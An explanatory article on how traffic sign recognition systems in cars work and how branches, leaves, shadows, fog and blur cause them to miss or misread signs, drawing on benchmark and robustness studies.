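# How weather, occlusion and partial visibility affect traffic sign recognition

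## How does a car read a traffic sign?

Traffic sign recognition is a driver-assistance function. A camera films the road ahead, and software finds the signs in the picture, identifies the type of each one and passes the result to the driver or to another part of the car. The camera is usually on the windscreen near the rear-view mirror, and the result appears on the instrument cluster, the central screen or a head-up projection (Menon, 2026, *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*). The most familiar use is reading speed limits. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA), for which the European Union sets approval standards, determines the limit from signs, maps or both, and warns the driver or limits the car's speed.

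Carmakers acknowledge that traffic sign recognition can fail in bad conditions. According to Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations*, the system may misread a sign, identify it late or miss it in rain, fog or snow, when mud or frost covers the sign, when trees hide part of it, or when dirt is in front of the camera. Volvo Cars' *Limitations of Road Sign Information* has a similar list. Neither company states how often these failures happen, or how much of a sign a branch must cover before the system misreads it. Both answers depend on which step of the recognition process fails.

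### From the camera to the dashboard

Edge-TSR, a research system, is a convenient example because *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) publishes its settings. It runs on a small computer that sells for $399 as a developer kit, and in road trials it took pictures with an ordinary webcam on the dashboard.

A car first uses a detector, a model that finds signs in the camera image. Edge-TSR runs its detector on every third frame and draws a box around each possible sign. A tracker links boxes across frames so that the software treats them as one physical sign. The software skips boxes below a minimum size. It extends each remaining box by a fifth of its width on the left and right and a fifth of its height at the top and bottom, then cuts out that area and scales it to a standard size.

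The crop then goes to a classifier, a model trained to assign each sign image to one of a fixed list of types (41 in Edge-TSR). The classifier returns a type and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Single readings fluctuate, so the software keeps the five most recent ones for each sign. When at least three of the five agree on a type and their average confidence is high enough, the software locks that label until it gets strong contrary evidence. Many production cars also compare the result with stored map data, which Edge-TSR does not do. Volvo Cars notes that in some markets its sign recognition works only in combination with a map. Mobileye, a supplier of camera systems, says a map can supply the speed limit when a tree blocks the sign.

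If the detector fails to find a sign, the car misses it, because the classifier only receives the parts of the image that the detector has boxed. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reports a test on about 35 minutes of driving through construction zones, with 39 signs showing either 25 or 55 mph. The system recognised 21 of them (53.85%), raised one false alarm and never gave a wrong speed. The paper attributes the misses to unstable predictions in poor visibility, such as night rain or heavy fog. The ratio of misses to misreadings should not be applied to other cars, because the designers favoured avoiding false detections over finding every sign, and the system had only two speed limits to tell apart.

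*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for a Qualcomm system that uses a laser scanner as well as a camera. The system missed 0.49% of signs in the company's own recordings. On a separate selection of difficult scenes, with frequent occlusions, its detector found 73% of signs in single frames. The two figures measure different things, but they are far enough apart that quoting either one alone could mislead.

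When a classifier fails, it tends to mistake a sign for another in the same family. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues found in *Man vs. Computer* that most methods in a 2011 contest on photographs of German signs confused speed limits mainly with other speed limits, and triangular danger signs with other triangular signs. The methods recognized the outline but got the number or pictogram wrong. Such errors are a problem for drivers because the number is the whole message of a speed limit sign.

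The last kind of error is reading a sign correctly but applying it to the wrong road. For example, the software reads a 50 sign that governs the exit lane, but the car is staying on the main road. Nissan warns about signs in adjacent lanes and speed stickers on buses and trucks. Mobileye (2023) has a commercial interest in this problem, but the hazards it describes are clear enough without relying on its word. False alerts may lead drivers to switch the function off, and a car that brakes for a limit that does not apply to it may be hit from behind.

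Combining the camera with map data does not always give the right speed limit. In *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography*, Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues (2010) describe a case in which their test car had entered an exit lane with a limit of 50. The map software still placed the car on the main road and returned 80, while the camera detected an 80 sign on the left that was meant for the main road. Because both sources gave the same wrong limit, weighting one more heavily than the other could not have corrected it. Their remedy was a rule that ignores any increase in the limit after a lane change into an exit. The Qualcomm system of Lazar and colleagues compares each sign's position with the lane geometry in a map and then checks whether the sign's content applies to the car's path.

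Bargeton and colleagues stress that the arrow that restricts a speed limit to one lane is often on a small plate below the main sign. If snow covers only that plate, the software can read the main sign correctly and still show the wrong limit.

### How a network turns pixels into a sign type

Most sign classifiers are convolutional neural networks. To such a network a picture is a grid of numbers: a colour crop of 48 by 48 pixels is 6,912 of them, one each for red, green and blue at every point. The basic operation, convolution, slides a small grid of weights across the picture. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function:

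$$f^{(l)}_{i,j} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{m,n} W^{(l)}_{m,n}\, f^{(l-1)}_{i+m,\,j+n} + b^{(l)}\Big)$$

Here *W* is the grid of weights, *b* the constant, σ the non-linear function, and *f* the value at row *i* and column *j* of layer *l*. A grid whose weights are positive on one side and negative on the other gives a large result at an edge in the picture and a result close to zero on a plain surface.

The network that won the 2011 contest for a team called IDSIA applies these operations in sequence. Its first layer applies 100 different grids of 7 by 7 weights to produce 100 maps, each marking where one small pattern occurs. A pooling step keeps the largest value in every 2 by 2 block of each map, which halves their width and height. Two more rounds of convolution and pooling follow, with 150 and then 250 maps, until each map has shrunk to 3 by 3 values. Each value then depends on a patch 32 pixels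 wide, two-thirds of the width of the crop, and can respond to something as large as a digit. Two final layers combine these values into 43 scores, one per sign type.

A function called softmax turns scores into confidences by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With three sign types and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the confidences are 67%, 24% and 9%. They always add up to 100%, even when the sign in the picture is not on the list. Confidence therefore measures how far one listed type outscored the others, not the chance of being right. When Mishra and colleagues drove past signs of unfamiliar design and signs of types missing from the list, accuracy fell to 37%, and the main failure was a confident wrong label on an unknown sign.

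The network learns its weights from labelled images instead of having engineers choose them. Training starts from more or less arbitrary values, compares the network's output with the correct label for thousands of images, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The procedure includes no rule that a red ring means a prohibition. The weights encode whatever distinguished the sign types in the training images, so the network can't learn a pattern that those images don't contain.

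In the 2011 contest, IDSIA's entry misclassified half the images of a single German right-of-way sign, a yellow diamond, because overexposure had bleached out most of the yellow. These errors made up more than 15% of the entry's mistakes. The network had apparently come to depend on the colour. People generally have no trouble with the sign, as Stallkamp and colleagues observe, because no other sign has its shape.

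This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) measured it by training a network on real photographs of 43 German sign types. The network scored 99.9% on other photographs from the same collection. It scored 89.4% and 87.4% on two computer-rendered sets of the same sign types, with dirt, wear and shadows, and 77.1% on an older rendered set. Rendered images differ from photographs in many ways, so dirt and shadow cannot explain the whole drop. But a network trained on the dirty, varied renderings scored 98.3% on the real photographs, which suggests that variety in the training images matters a good deal.

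### How many pixels a sign gets

The camera's geometry sets a limit that no classifier can overcome. An object's width in the image, in pixels, is the camera's focal length (also in pixels) times the object's real width, divided by its distance. For example, a car travelling at 72 km/h (20 metres per second) might have a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels and be approaching a sign 0.6 m across, with a twig 3 cm thick hanging directly in front of it.

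| Distance to sign | Width of sign | Width of twig | Time until the car passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 6 pixels | 0.3 pixels | 10 s |
| 100 m | 12 pixels | 0.6 pixels | 5 s |
| 50 m | 24 pixels | 1.2 pixels | 2.5 s |
| 25 m | 48 pixels | 2.4 pixels | 1.25 s |

The sign's width in the camera image doubles each time the distance halves, so the car gets its best view late in its approach. The twig hides a twentieth of the sign's width at every distance, but at 50 m it is only about one pixel wide and blurs into the digits. At 25 m it is about two pixels wide and appears as a separate line. A longer lens or a larger sign changes these pixel counts but not the pattern; Lazar and colleagues give the size of a sign at 200 m as 10 by 10 pixels.

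The software also has little time to read a sign. At about this speed, Edge-TSR's car travels some 4 m between runs of the detector. If a hedge hides the sign until the car is 25 m away, the software has about six chances to read it. The closest views are not always the best, because a nearby sign moves quickly across the picture and blurs. In the 2011 contest, the best human reader made no mistakes on images wider than 45 pixels, while the algorithms, after improving with image size, did slightly worse on the very largest images.

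### What the accuracy figures measure

That contest used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has more than 50,000 images of 43 sign types and is still the best-known test in the field. IDSIA's committee of networks classified 99.46% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.22% for the best human participant and 98.84% for the human average. With 12,630 test images, the networks made roughly 70 mistakes and the best person just under 100. The people were classifying cropped images of single signs on a screen, which no driver does. Networks now score so close to 100% on GTSRB that the benchmark is barely useful for comparing them.

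The images also came from a favourable sample. Stallkamp and colleagues took them from about ten hours of daytime video and discarded every sign that appeared in fewer than 30 frames, or 1.2 seconds of film. This was a sensible way to get a balanced collection, but it will also have removed some signs that came into view late from behind a truck or a tree.

In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled TS-1M, a collection of 1,267,558 images of 454 sign types from sources around the world, including artificially altered copies. On TS-1M, ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, scores 92.6%, and CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, scores 95.3%. LLaVA, a language model with image input, scores highest, at 97.0%, after training with written descriptions of each sign's setting and rule. However, LLaVA handles only about 8 images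 a second on a powerful desktop graphics card, against 434 for ResNet50, so its score is a poor guide to what a cheap chip in a car could achieve. All these scores are lower than those on GTSRB, largely because the models must distinguish 454 sign types instead of 43.

Zhao and colleagues also report results for crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels, which in the example above means any sign more than 40 m away. ResNet50 drops to 87.7% and CLIP to 93.1%. They call this their low-clarity test, but they choose the crops only by size. They don't measure the effects of rain or branches separately, and the whole benchmark uses signs that someone has already found and cropped.

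Clean accuracy is the share of signs read correctly when they are fully visible in good conditions. A corruption is a change to the image that leaves the sign's meaning intact, such as rain, blur or haze, and its severity level is a numbered step in its strength, often from 1 to 5. Occlusion occurs when something between the camera and a sign covers part of the sign, and the occlusion level is the percentage of the sign's face that is covered. Lazar and colleagues sort signs into five occlusion levels, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. They want to use these labels so that hidden signs don't count against the detector. This helps an engineer look for faults in the model, but a driver still misses a speed limit when a hedge hides the sign.

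A score near 99% on mostly clear crops mainly measures accuracy on clear images and is a poor measure of accuracy on the rest. If one test image in a hundred showed a sign half covered by leaves, a classifier that got all of those wrong and everything else right would still score 99%.

Recognition models do worse on continuous video than on selected still images, even when the test doesn't single out bad weather. Mishra and colleagues took three published models that had done well on still images of Indian roads at night and ran them on the videos the stills came from. Their scores, on a detection measure that penalises both missed signs and false alarms, fell from 90.0 to 60.5, from 90.8 to 70.5 and from 94.5 to 65.7. The camera and the streets were the same in both tests, but the still images had been chosen to leave out frames with severe glare or motion blur, while the video test kept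 every frame.

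## Why does a branch across a sign cause a misreading?

A branch in front of a sign can cause a failure in three ways. It can hide the part that distinguishes the sign from similar ones. It can add edges and colours that make the classifier more likely to choose another sign type. Or it can break up the sign's outline so badly that the detector misses the sign. The driver sees only a wrong speed limit or none, and can't tell which of these happened.

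### Hiding the part that matters

European speed limit signs share a red ring, a white face and, usually, a final zero. A 30 and an 80 differ only on the left side of the first digit, where the 8 has strokes that close its two loops. If a leaf covers those strokes, the rest fits both signs equally well. On a sign 60 cm across, covering a strip 5 cm wide and 25 cm high, about 4% of the face, is enough. Snow could cover the bottom quarter of the same sign's height, about 20% of the face, and hide only white paint and part of the ring.

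A person who sees the leaf knows that there may be strokes behind it. An ordinary classifier responds only to the pixels it gets, and if it finds no strokes where an 8 should have them, it counts that in favour of a 3. Some invented scores show how much this matters. Suppose the ring, the zero and the right side of the first digit give 4 points each to "80" and "30". The left side then adds 2 points to the type it matches and takes 1 point from the other. Softmax, the function that turns scores into confidences, gives these results for a sign that really says 80:

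| What the camera sees | Score for 80 | Score for 30 | Confidence in 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sign | 6 | 3 | 95% |
| Left side of the 8 covered, and the classifier treats the cover as blank | 3 | 6 | 5% |
| Left side covered, and the classifier ignores that area | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Digits fully visible, but a twig's edge adds 4 points to 30 | 6 | 7 | 27% |

With the left side covered, the picture doesn't show which limit is correct, so a classifier should rate the possible limits as equally likely. The classifier in the second row is instead 95% confident in the wrong limit.

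Models confuse signs that share an outline even when nothing covers them. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) reports that several models often mixed up the moped and bicycle signs and misread the sign for children as the one for a cyclist crossing. A branch that covers part of the pictogram leaves even less to tell such signs apart. These mix-ups can be dangerous. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades the danger of every confusion between German signs from 0 to 2, and gives the top grade to mistaking a 30 for an 80 or an 80 for a 30.

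### Adding false evidence

The fault in the last row of the table is different because the whole number is visible. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, explain this fault using the example of a cat sitting in front of a car. The parts of a network that respond to fur become active and distort its response to the car. A plain grey mask of the same size would activate fewer of those parts. They also tested a network with an added memory that restores incomplete patterns. The memory raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% when plain masks covered most of each object, but did not improve it when real objects were used instead of masks.

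A shadow is a good test of this explanation because it adds a sharp edge without hiding any of the sign. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) simulated a shadow that moved across a German 30 km/h sign as the sun moved. Although the digits stayed legible throughout, the classifier read the sign correctly at first, then as an 80 for two minutes, then as a 20 for about 45 seconds, and then correctly again.

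A leaf hides part of a sign but also adds visual detail of its own, which makes its effect harder to interpret. In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim (2024) placed pictures of single leaves on photographs of five American signs and measured how the edges in each image changed. Leaves that caused a misreading changed the average brightness of the edges by 7.5%, compared with 3.7% for leaves that didn't. This fits the idea that leaves add false evidence, but there were only 15 images and the two groups overlap. A maple leaf changed the edges of a yield sign by 7.2% without causing an error, while an oak leaf caused one on a turn-right sign after changing its edges by 0.1%.

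Foliage is also full of gaps, which seem to make recognition harder. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) covered pictures of animals and other objects with either solid boxes or grids of thin lines, at the same occlusion levels. People and the best model, Swin, did about equally well with heavy solid cover. With grids, the model did clearly worse than people, and at the heaviest level the results for the two kinds of cover differed by about 9 percentage points.

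Swin first cuts the picture into small squares, typically 4 by 4 pixels. A large box covers some squares and leaves others clean, so the network can rely on the clean ones, but thin lines cover part of nearly every square. The twig in the earlier example, 1 pixel wide at 50 m and 2 pixels wide at 25 m, is thin enough to do the same. Only five people took part in each of these tests, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

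### Losing the sign before anyone reads it

Many detectors first propose regions of the picture that might contain an object and then examine each one. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the proposed boxes have the wrong position and size when something covers part of the object. Older systems that search for a sign's colour and shape also have trouble, according to *Traffic Sign Recognition with Deep Learning*, a Brazilian study of signs behind vegetation. A branch across a red ring splits the shape they search for into two arcs.

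A badly placed box can distort even the visible part of a sign, which is a subtler problem than a missing box. Suppose a hedge hides the right half of a sign 60 cm across, and the detector boxes only the visible half, 30 cm wide and 60 cm high. Edge-TSR, the research system described earlier, would extend the box by a fifth on each side and cut out an area 42 cm wide and 84 cm high. If the classifier expects a square picture, scaling the cutout to fit makes the visible digit twice as wide as it should be relative to its height.

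Tests on cropped signs don't measure this kind of failure, so a classifier's accuracy on cropped images of covered signs is probably higher than that of a car's full recognition system facing the same branches.

### Why a stop sign survives

A stop sign is the only octagonal sign on the road, and it is also red, so a branch that hides the word still leaves a shape and colour that no other sign combines. Speed limit signs differ from one another only in the number, so a branch that hides the number removes the one feature that distinguishes them.

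Etim's results follow this pattern. The network had learned 16 American sign types, and the leaves covered between a tenth and a half of each sign. For each sign and leaf, the table gives the network's reading and confidence at the most damaging leaf placement found.

| Sign | Maple leaf | Oak leaf | Poplar leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | correct (70%) | correct (76%) | correct (87%) |
| Stop | pedestrian crossing (59%) | correct (65%) | correct (88%) |
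| Turn right | pedestrian crossing (63%) | signal ahead (42%) | added lane (38%) |
| Pedestrian crossing | signal ahead (78%) | signal ahead (80%) | signal ahead (82%) |
| Merge | pedestrian crossing (97%) | pedestrian crossing (97%) | pedestrian crossing (97%) |

The network recognized the yield sign, a triangle standing on its point, under every leaf, and the stop sign under two of three. It misread the merge and pedestrian crossing signs every time, always as another of the yellow diamonds used for warnings on American roads, which differ only in their pictograms. With only one photograph per sign, some of the difference could come from the particular photographs, but signs with more distinctive shapes would be expected to be easier to recognize.

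Stop signs can still be mistaken for other signs, and the maple leaf caused one to be misread as a pedestrian crossing. A distinctive outline helps only if enough of it shows and the network has learned to use it. The German right-of-way sign in the 2011 contest also had a unique shape, but the winning network failed on it when the colour washed out.

### The same area in different places

*Beyond Accuracy* (Noe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount and the position of cover separately. It tested GPT-4o, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures), on 30 British signs at seven levels of visibility, from 100% down to 10%. In the partly hidden images, a rectangle covered the sign either in a random position or from the bottom edge upwards, like a vehicle directly in front. This gave 390 images. GPT-4o answered three times per image with each of four prompting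 methods, for 4,680 answers in all.

The position of a cover affected recognition even when the covered area was the same. A cover that rose from the bottom reduced recognition gradually, because many of the signs have their text and symbols in the upper part. On a "no stopping" sign, for example, the hours stayed visible until about 70% of the sign was covered. A randomly placed rectangle caused a steeper drop between full and half visibility, because it could cover the text immediately.

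The model did not pick from a list. It described each sign's meaning in words, so someone or something had to grade the descriptions. GPT-4o did this as well. One grader gave each answer a mark from 0 to 10, and a stricter one decided yes or no whether the answer meant the same as a reference text. The published counts allow a comparison of the two, with both kinds of cover and all four ways of prompting together:

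| Share of sign covered | Answers | Marked above 7 | Marked above 7 and accepted by the strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 360 | 217 (60%) | 170 (47%) |
| 20% | 720 | 319 (44%) | 217 (30%) |
| 30% | 720 | 283 (39%) | 205 (28%) |
| 50% | 720 | 205 (28%) | 149 (21%) |
| 70% | 720 | 54 (8%) | 20 (3%) |
| 80% | 720 | 66 (9%) | 30 (4%) |
| 90% | 720 | 37 (5%) | 17 (2%) |

Either way, the sharpest drop comes between 50% and 70% cover. The small rise at 80% is probably chance, since the test used only 30 signs and placed the rectangles at random.

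The model's measured performance at any level of coverage depends on the grader. When at least 70% of the sign was covered, the strict grader rejected more than half of the answers that the lenient grader had marked above 7 out of 10. Some of those were presumably guesses that sounded plausible, but the strict grader also seems to have been too strict. When the first author checked 49 answers by hand, she agreed with it on 32 and accepted the other 17, all of which it had rejected. Her marks from 0 to 10 followed the lenient grader's closely, with a correlation of 0.81. Her check is weak evidence because she was the only checker and had written the grading rules. The model was also grading its own answers, and Noe and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

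The shape of the decline is more useful than the percentages. Even with nothing covered, 40% of answers scored 7 or less, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in stating the rule rather than seeing the sign. GPT-4o also dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to what the best current models can do. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its average mark only from 4.9 to 5.3, and dividing the work among three specialised prompts lowered the average to 3.4.

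### Photographs of signs behind real branches

Rectangles placed over signs are easy to control but don't look much like trees. For *Training a Neural Network for Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025), Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues asked volunteers to photograph real signs in cities, some fully visible and others behind branches, billboards or other objects. The resulting dataset contains 5,746 photographs of 26 sign types.

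Their main test used YOLO11x, a widely available recognition network, which they trained on 11,000 images of fully visible signs. It scored 95% on fully visible signs and 64% on partly hidden ones, and did worst when more than 50 to 60% of the sign was covered. GPT-4o's performance also dropped sharply at roughly that level of coverage, but the two experiments differ so much that the match may be a coincidence.

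They then tried to make up for the missing examples by pasting squares, stripes and other shapes onto pictures of visible signs. Models trained on these pictures scored between 55% and 82% on real hidden signs. This result is inconclusive, because YOLO11x scored 64% without any such training. *Data Augmentation for Occlusion Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Using Deep Learning* reports a clearer benefit for 11 German speed limit signs: training with random cover improved accuracy by 17% when 61 to 70% of the sign was covered. However, that test used the same kind of artificial cover as the training.

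Training on real photographs of both kinds gave the best results. A network that Gimaletdinova and colleagues designed reached 96%, and VGG16, an older standard network that they retrained completely, reached 99%.

Branches surely explain a good part of the 31-point gap in the classifier's accuracy between visible and hidden signs, but the study doesn't show how much. The volunteers photographed the two groups separately, so the groups may also differ in distance, light, background and the mix of sign types. Nobody photographed the same sign before and after trimming the branch. The study therefore also doesn't establish that better training data recovers nearly all the accuracy lost to branches.

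The collection is also uneven. Three sign types account for 51.5% of the photographs and the ten rarest for 4.4%, and one type has only one photograph of a visible sign. The researchers therefore used only 12 types and added images from another collection. Only one of the 12 is a speed limit, 40. The model can't confuse a 30 with an 80 because the experiment includes neither, so it doesn't test the error that makes covered speed limit signs so troublesome.

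The 99% accuracy covers visible and hidden signs together, so accuracy on hidden signs alone could have been as low as 98% if they made up half the test pictures, or 90% if they made up a tenth. The paper doesn't give the proportion. It also doesn't state whether pictures of the same physical sign could appear in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier.

The study's results for EfficientNetB0 and ResNet need even more caution. The researchers also trained these two models on visible signs, and they scored 56.25% and 52.08% on hidden ones. But the paper gives no score for either on visible signs, and both had scored little more than 50% in a separate test with only their last layer retrained, so they may simply have been poorly trained. The smallest test set that could produce both percentages has 48 pictures (27 and 25 correct answers), and with so few, chance alone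 could shift a score by more than ten points either way.

### Average and worst placement

All these scores are averages over whatever cover happened to be in the pictures. An average can look excellent while a dangerous placement exists for every sign. Let *P* be the set of places where a patch of a given size can lie on one sign, and let *c(p)* be 1 if the classifier reads the sign correctly with the patch at place *p*, and 0 if not. Then

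$$A_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} c(p), \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \min_{p \in P} c(p)$$

A patch of 5 by 5 pixels can sit in 26 × 26 = 676 positions on a picture of 30 by 30 pixels. If the classifier misreads the sign when the patch is at 7 of those positions, its accuracy on that picture is about 99% averaged over all positions and zero in the worst case.

*OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that can prove whether there is any position where a patch would cause a misreading, instead of testing a sample of positions. The paper reports checks on 21 German signs with a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. When the patch could change each pixel's brightness by up to 5% of the full range, the network misread 9 of the 21 signs for at least one patch position. At up to 40%, it misread 19. In one example, such a patch makes the network read a 70 as a 30. The mathematics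 is exact, but it covers small, simple networks that are easier to analyse than the ones in cars. It also allows for the most harmful brightness pattern as well as the most harmful position, and real leaves can't produce as wide a range of patterns.

Zhong and colleagues tested a more natural kind of disturbance, shadows, on two convolutional networks that read about 99% of unshaded signs correctly. When they put a triangular shadow of typical darkness in the worst place they could find, the networks misread 98% of American signs and 90% of German ones. Faint shadows, which removed only 30% of the lightness, still caused errors on 73% and 67%. Training on randomly placed shadows gave only partial protection against the worst ones, reducing failures from 98% to 59% for the American signs and from 90% to 74% for the German ones.

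A leaf that lands on a sign at random will usually do less harm than these figures suggest, because they describe the worst placement. Worst-case results are therefore a poor estimate of how often cars misread signs. They are better evidence that a small, harmless-looking change can produce a stable and confident error. In an outdoor trial, Zhong and colleagues cast a chosen shadow on an American 25 mph sign and filmed it while moving closer. The classifier misread all 220 frames, 96% of them as 35. A rule like Edge-TSR's, which requires three of five readings to agree, would probably have accepted the 35.

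Whether an approaching car gets to see the hidden part of a sign depends on whether the cover hangs in front of the sign or is stuck to it. For example, a sign might stand 3 m to the side of the camera's path, with a twig hanging 2 m in front of it. From 100 m away, the twig appears about 6 cm to one side of the point directly behind it on the sign, and from 25 m, about 26 cm. The twig therefore slides across a third of the face of a 60 cm sign during the approach, covering different parts in different frames, so voting over several frames can help. Voting does little against a leaf or a patch of snow stuck to the sign, because it covers the same part in every frame.

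### How people read a half-hidden sign

Most of the evidence on how well people recognize partly hidden objects comes from objects other than signs. Zhu and colleagues showed 25 people pictures of vehicles behind animals, furniture and other things, mostly with 60 to 80% of the vehicle hidden. The people named 93.3% correctly. Three standard neural networks, trained only on uncovered vehicles, classified between 50.0% and 62.6% correctly.

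The comparison somewhat overstates how well people did. They could type any word, and the researchers left out 5,359 of 25,000 answers because they fitted none of the five vehicle types or more than one. Counting all of those as wrong would lower the human score to about 73%. But the networks only had to choose among the five types, while the people didn't know the options.

Newer networks have come closer to people at recognizing partly covered objects. Kassaw and colleagues tested both on 23 types of object with real occlusion. People scored 95% with nothing covered, 86% with up to half of the object covered and 80% with more than half covered. Swin, a newer network, scored 94%, 84% and 77%, while the older ResNet-50 scored 76%, 70% and 59%. All the models lost accuracy at a similar rate, so the ones best on uncovered objects were generally also the best on covered ones.

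People seem to take longer to recognize partly hidden objects. *Recurrent Connectivity Aids Recognition of Partly Occluded Objects* (2019) cites experiments in which both people's answers and their brain responses came later when something partly covered the object. Researchers attribute the delay to competition through sideways connections, which carry signals within one stage of processing. An ordinary convolutional network passes information only from each stage to the next. In *Recurrent Connections Aid Occluded Object Recognition by Discounting Occluders*, Ernst, Triesch and Burwick (2019) added sideways and backward connections to a network that read digits lying behind other digits. With these connections, the network's internal representation of a covered digit became more similar to its representation of the same digit uncovered.

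A driver may also assume that the car can recognise any sign the driver can. Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Human perception of AI capabilities* that people rated an AI system as worse than themselves at recognising road signs, yet overestimated how well it would cope with images altered to mislead it. The study concerned tampering rather than branches, but in both cases a classifier can misread a sign that looks readable to a person.

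### Models that use only the visible parts

A classifier that could distinguish a sign from whatever covers it would avoid the confident error in the second row of the first table. Part-based models attempt this. Zhu and colleagues built one that works in two stages. It first looks for small fragments, which vote for a larger part, such as a tail light or a number plate, if they are arranged correctly. The parts then vote for a type of vehicle if they are in plausible positions. A hidden part casts no vote, but the visible ones can still be enough to identify the vehicle.

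This model scored 67.0% on the heavily covered vehicles, 4.4 points more than the best standard network, though it lost 1.8 points on uncovered ones. But when Kassaw and colleagues ran a harder test, a later part-based design called CompositionalNet came last, with 68% on clear pictures and 44% on heavily covered ones. A better general-purpose network helped far more than a design made specially for occlusion. Kassaw and colleagues suspect that CompositionalNet performs badly when objects and scenes vary widely.

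Part-based models might work better on signs than on animals, because signs are flat and rigid and follow a fixed layout. Results so far are mixed. *New Dark Area Sensitive Tone Mapping* describes D-patches, a detector that searches for a sign's most distinctive patches instead of its whole outline. The detector scored 100% on a German test set but 72% on a Korean one, and failed on poorly lit signs. Gimaletdinova and colleagues summarise a 2022 method by Mannan and colleagues that prioritises the visible parts of a sign and ignores the rest. On a mixture of visible and covered signs, 81% of its detections were correct and it found 79% of the signs.

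No such model can identify a digit whose distinguishing strokes are hidden. At best it scores 30 and 80 equally, and the car must then check a map or wait for a better view. A 2023 method by Luo and colleagues, also in that summary, merges several frames from the moving car into one complete picture of the sign. The obstruction must shift relative to the sign as the car approaches, so the method can work for a branch hanging some way in front of the sign but not for a leaf stuck to the digit.

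## What do rain, snow, fog and a dirty lens do to sign recognition?

Weather can change every pixel of a sign at once by weakening the light from it, adding stray light or blurring its details together, whereas a branch changes only the part of the picture it covers. How bad a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for software to read. Software that rescales brightness can often read a sign in a nearly black picture, but a moderate blur may make the number on the sign permanently unreadable.

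### Fog and contrast

Fog consists of tiny water droplets that scatter light. They deflect some of the sign's light away from the camera, and they deflect daylight from elsewhere into it. The standard formula adds the two effects:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-b d}$$

Here *I* is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, and *J* is the brightness it would record in clear air. The transmission *t* is the share of light that gets through, between 0 and 1. *A* is the brightness of the fog itself, roughly that of the horizon. *d* is the distance to the object in metres, and *b* is how strongly each metre of fog weakens the light. The number e is about 2.718.

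A classifier relies on the difference in brightness between a sign's white face and its black digit. Both are at the same distance, so the *A* term is the same in their two formulas and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This leaves the clear-air difference multiplied by *t*, so the transmission *t* is also the fraction of contrast that remains.

Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. Since e to the power of −3 is about 5%, *b* is about 3 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 200 m, *b* is 0.015 per metre, and a sign 50 m away keeps e to the power of −0.75, or 47%, of its contrast. The same calculation gives these values:

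| Distance to sign | Visibility 1,000 m | Visibility 200 m | Visibility 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 74% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 50 m | 86% | 47% | 5% |
| 25 m | 93% | 69% | 22% |

Suppose a camera records brightness from 0 to 255, with the sign's face at 200 and its digits at 30 in clear air. If the fog has a brightness of 180 and the transmission is 47%, the camera records the face at 189 and the digits at 109. The sign looks washed out, but a gap of 80 levels is still more than enough for a computer to distinguish the digits from the face. In the thickest fog in the table, a sign 100 m away has a gap of less than one level, which random noise in the camera sensor would hide. Fog mainly shortens the distance over which the car can read the sign, and drivers who slow down regain some of the lost reading time.

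Fog impairs sign recognition more at night, because the headlight beam must travel through it to the sign and back, and loses light each way. When visibility is 200 m, a sign 50 m away keeps 22% of its contrast, compared with 47% by day. Fog close to the car also reflects the headlights into the camera.

### Why darkness does less harm than blur

Many classifiers normalise brightness before they look at a picture. A common method subtracts the picture's average brightness *m* from each pixel value *x* and divides the result by the standard deviation *s*, a measure of how widely the values spread:

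$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

If darkness or fog changes every value from *x* to *ax* + *c*, with *a* above zero, the average *m* becomes *am* + *c* and the standard deviation *s* becomes *as*. Subtracting the average removes *c*, and dividing by the standard deviation removes *a*, so *z* doesn't change. In simple darkness, *a* is less than 1 and *c* is zero. In even fog, *a* is the transmission and *c* is the added light. The effects don't cancel perfectly in real pictures, because the background in the crop is farther away than the sign and sensor noise doesn't shrink along with the contrast.

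Blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. A row of pixels across some fine strokes might have values of 0, 100, 0 and 100. Darkening the row to a tenth of its brightness gives 0, 10, 0 and 10, and normalisation restores the original pattern. But averaging each pixel with the next gives 50, 50 and 50, and no rescaling of brightness can recover the strokes. With the camera in the earlier example, a stroke 5 cm wide on a sign 50 m away is only 2 pixels across, so even a small blur can merge the two sides of an 8.

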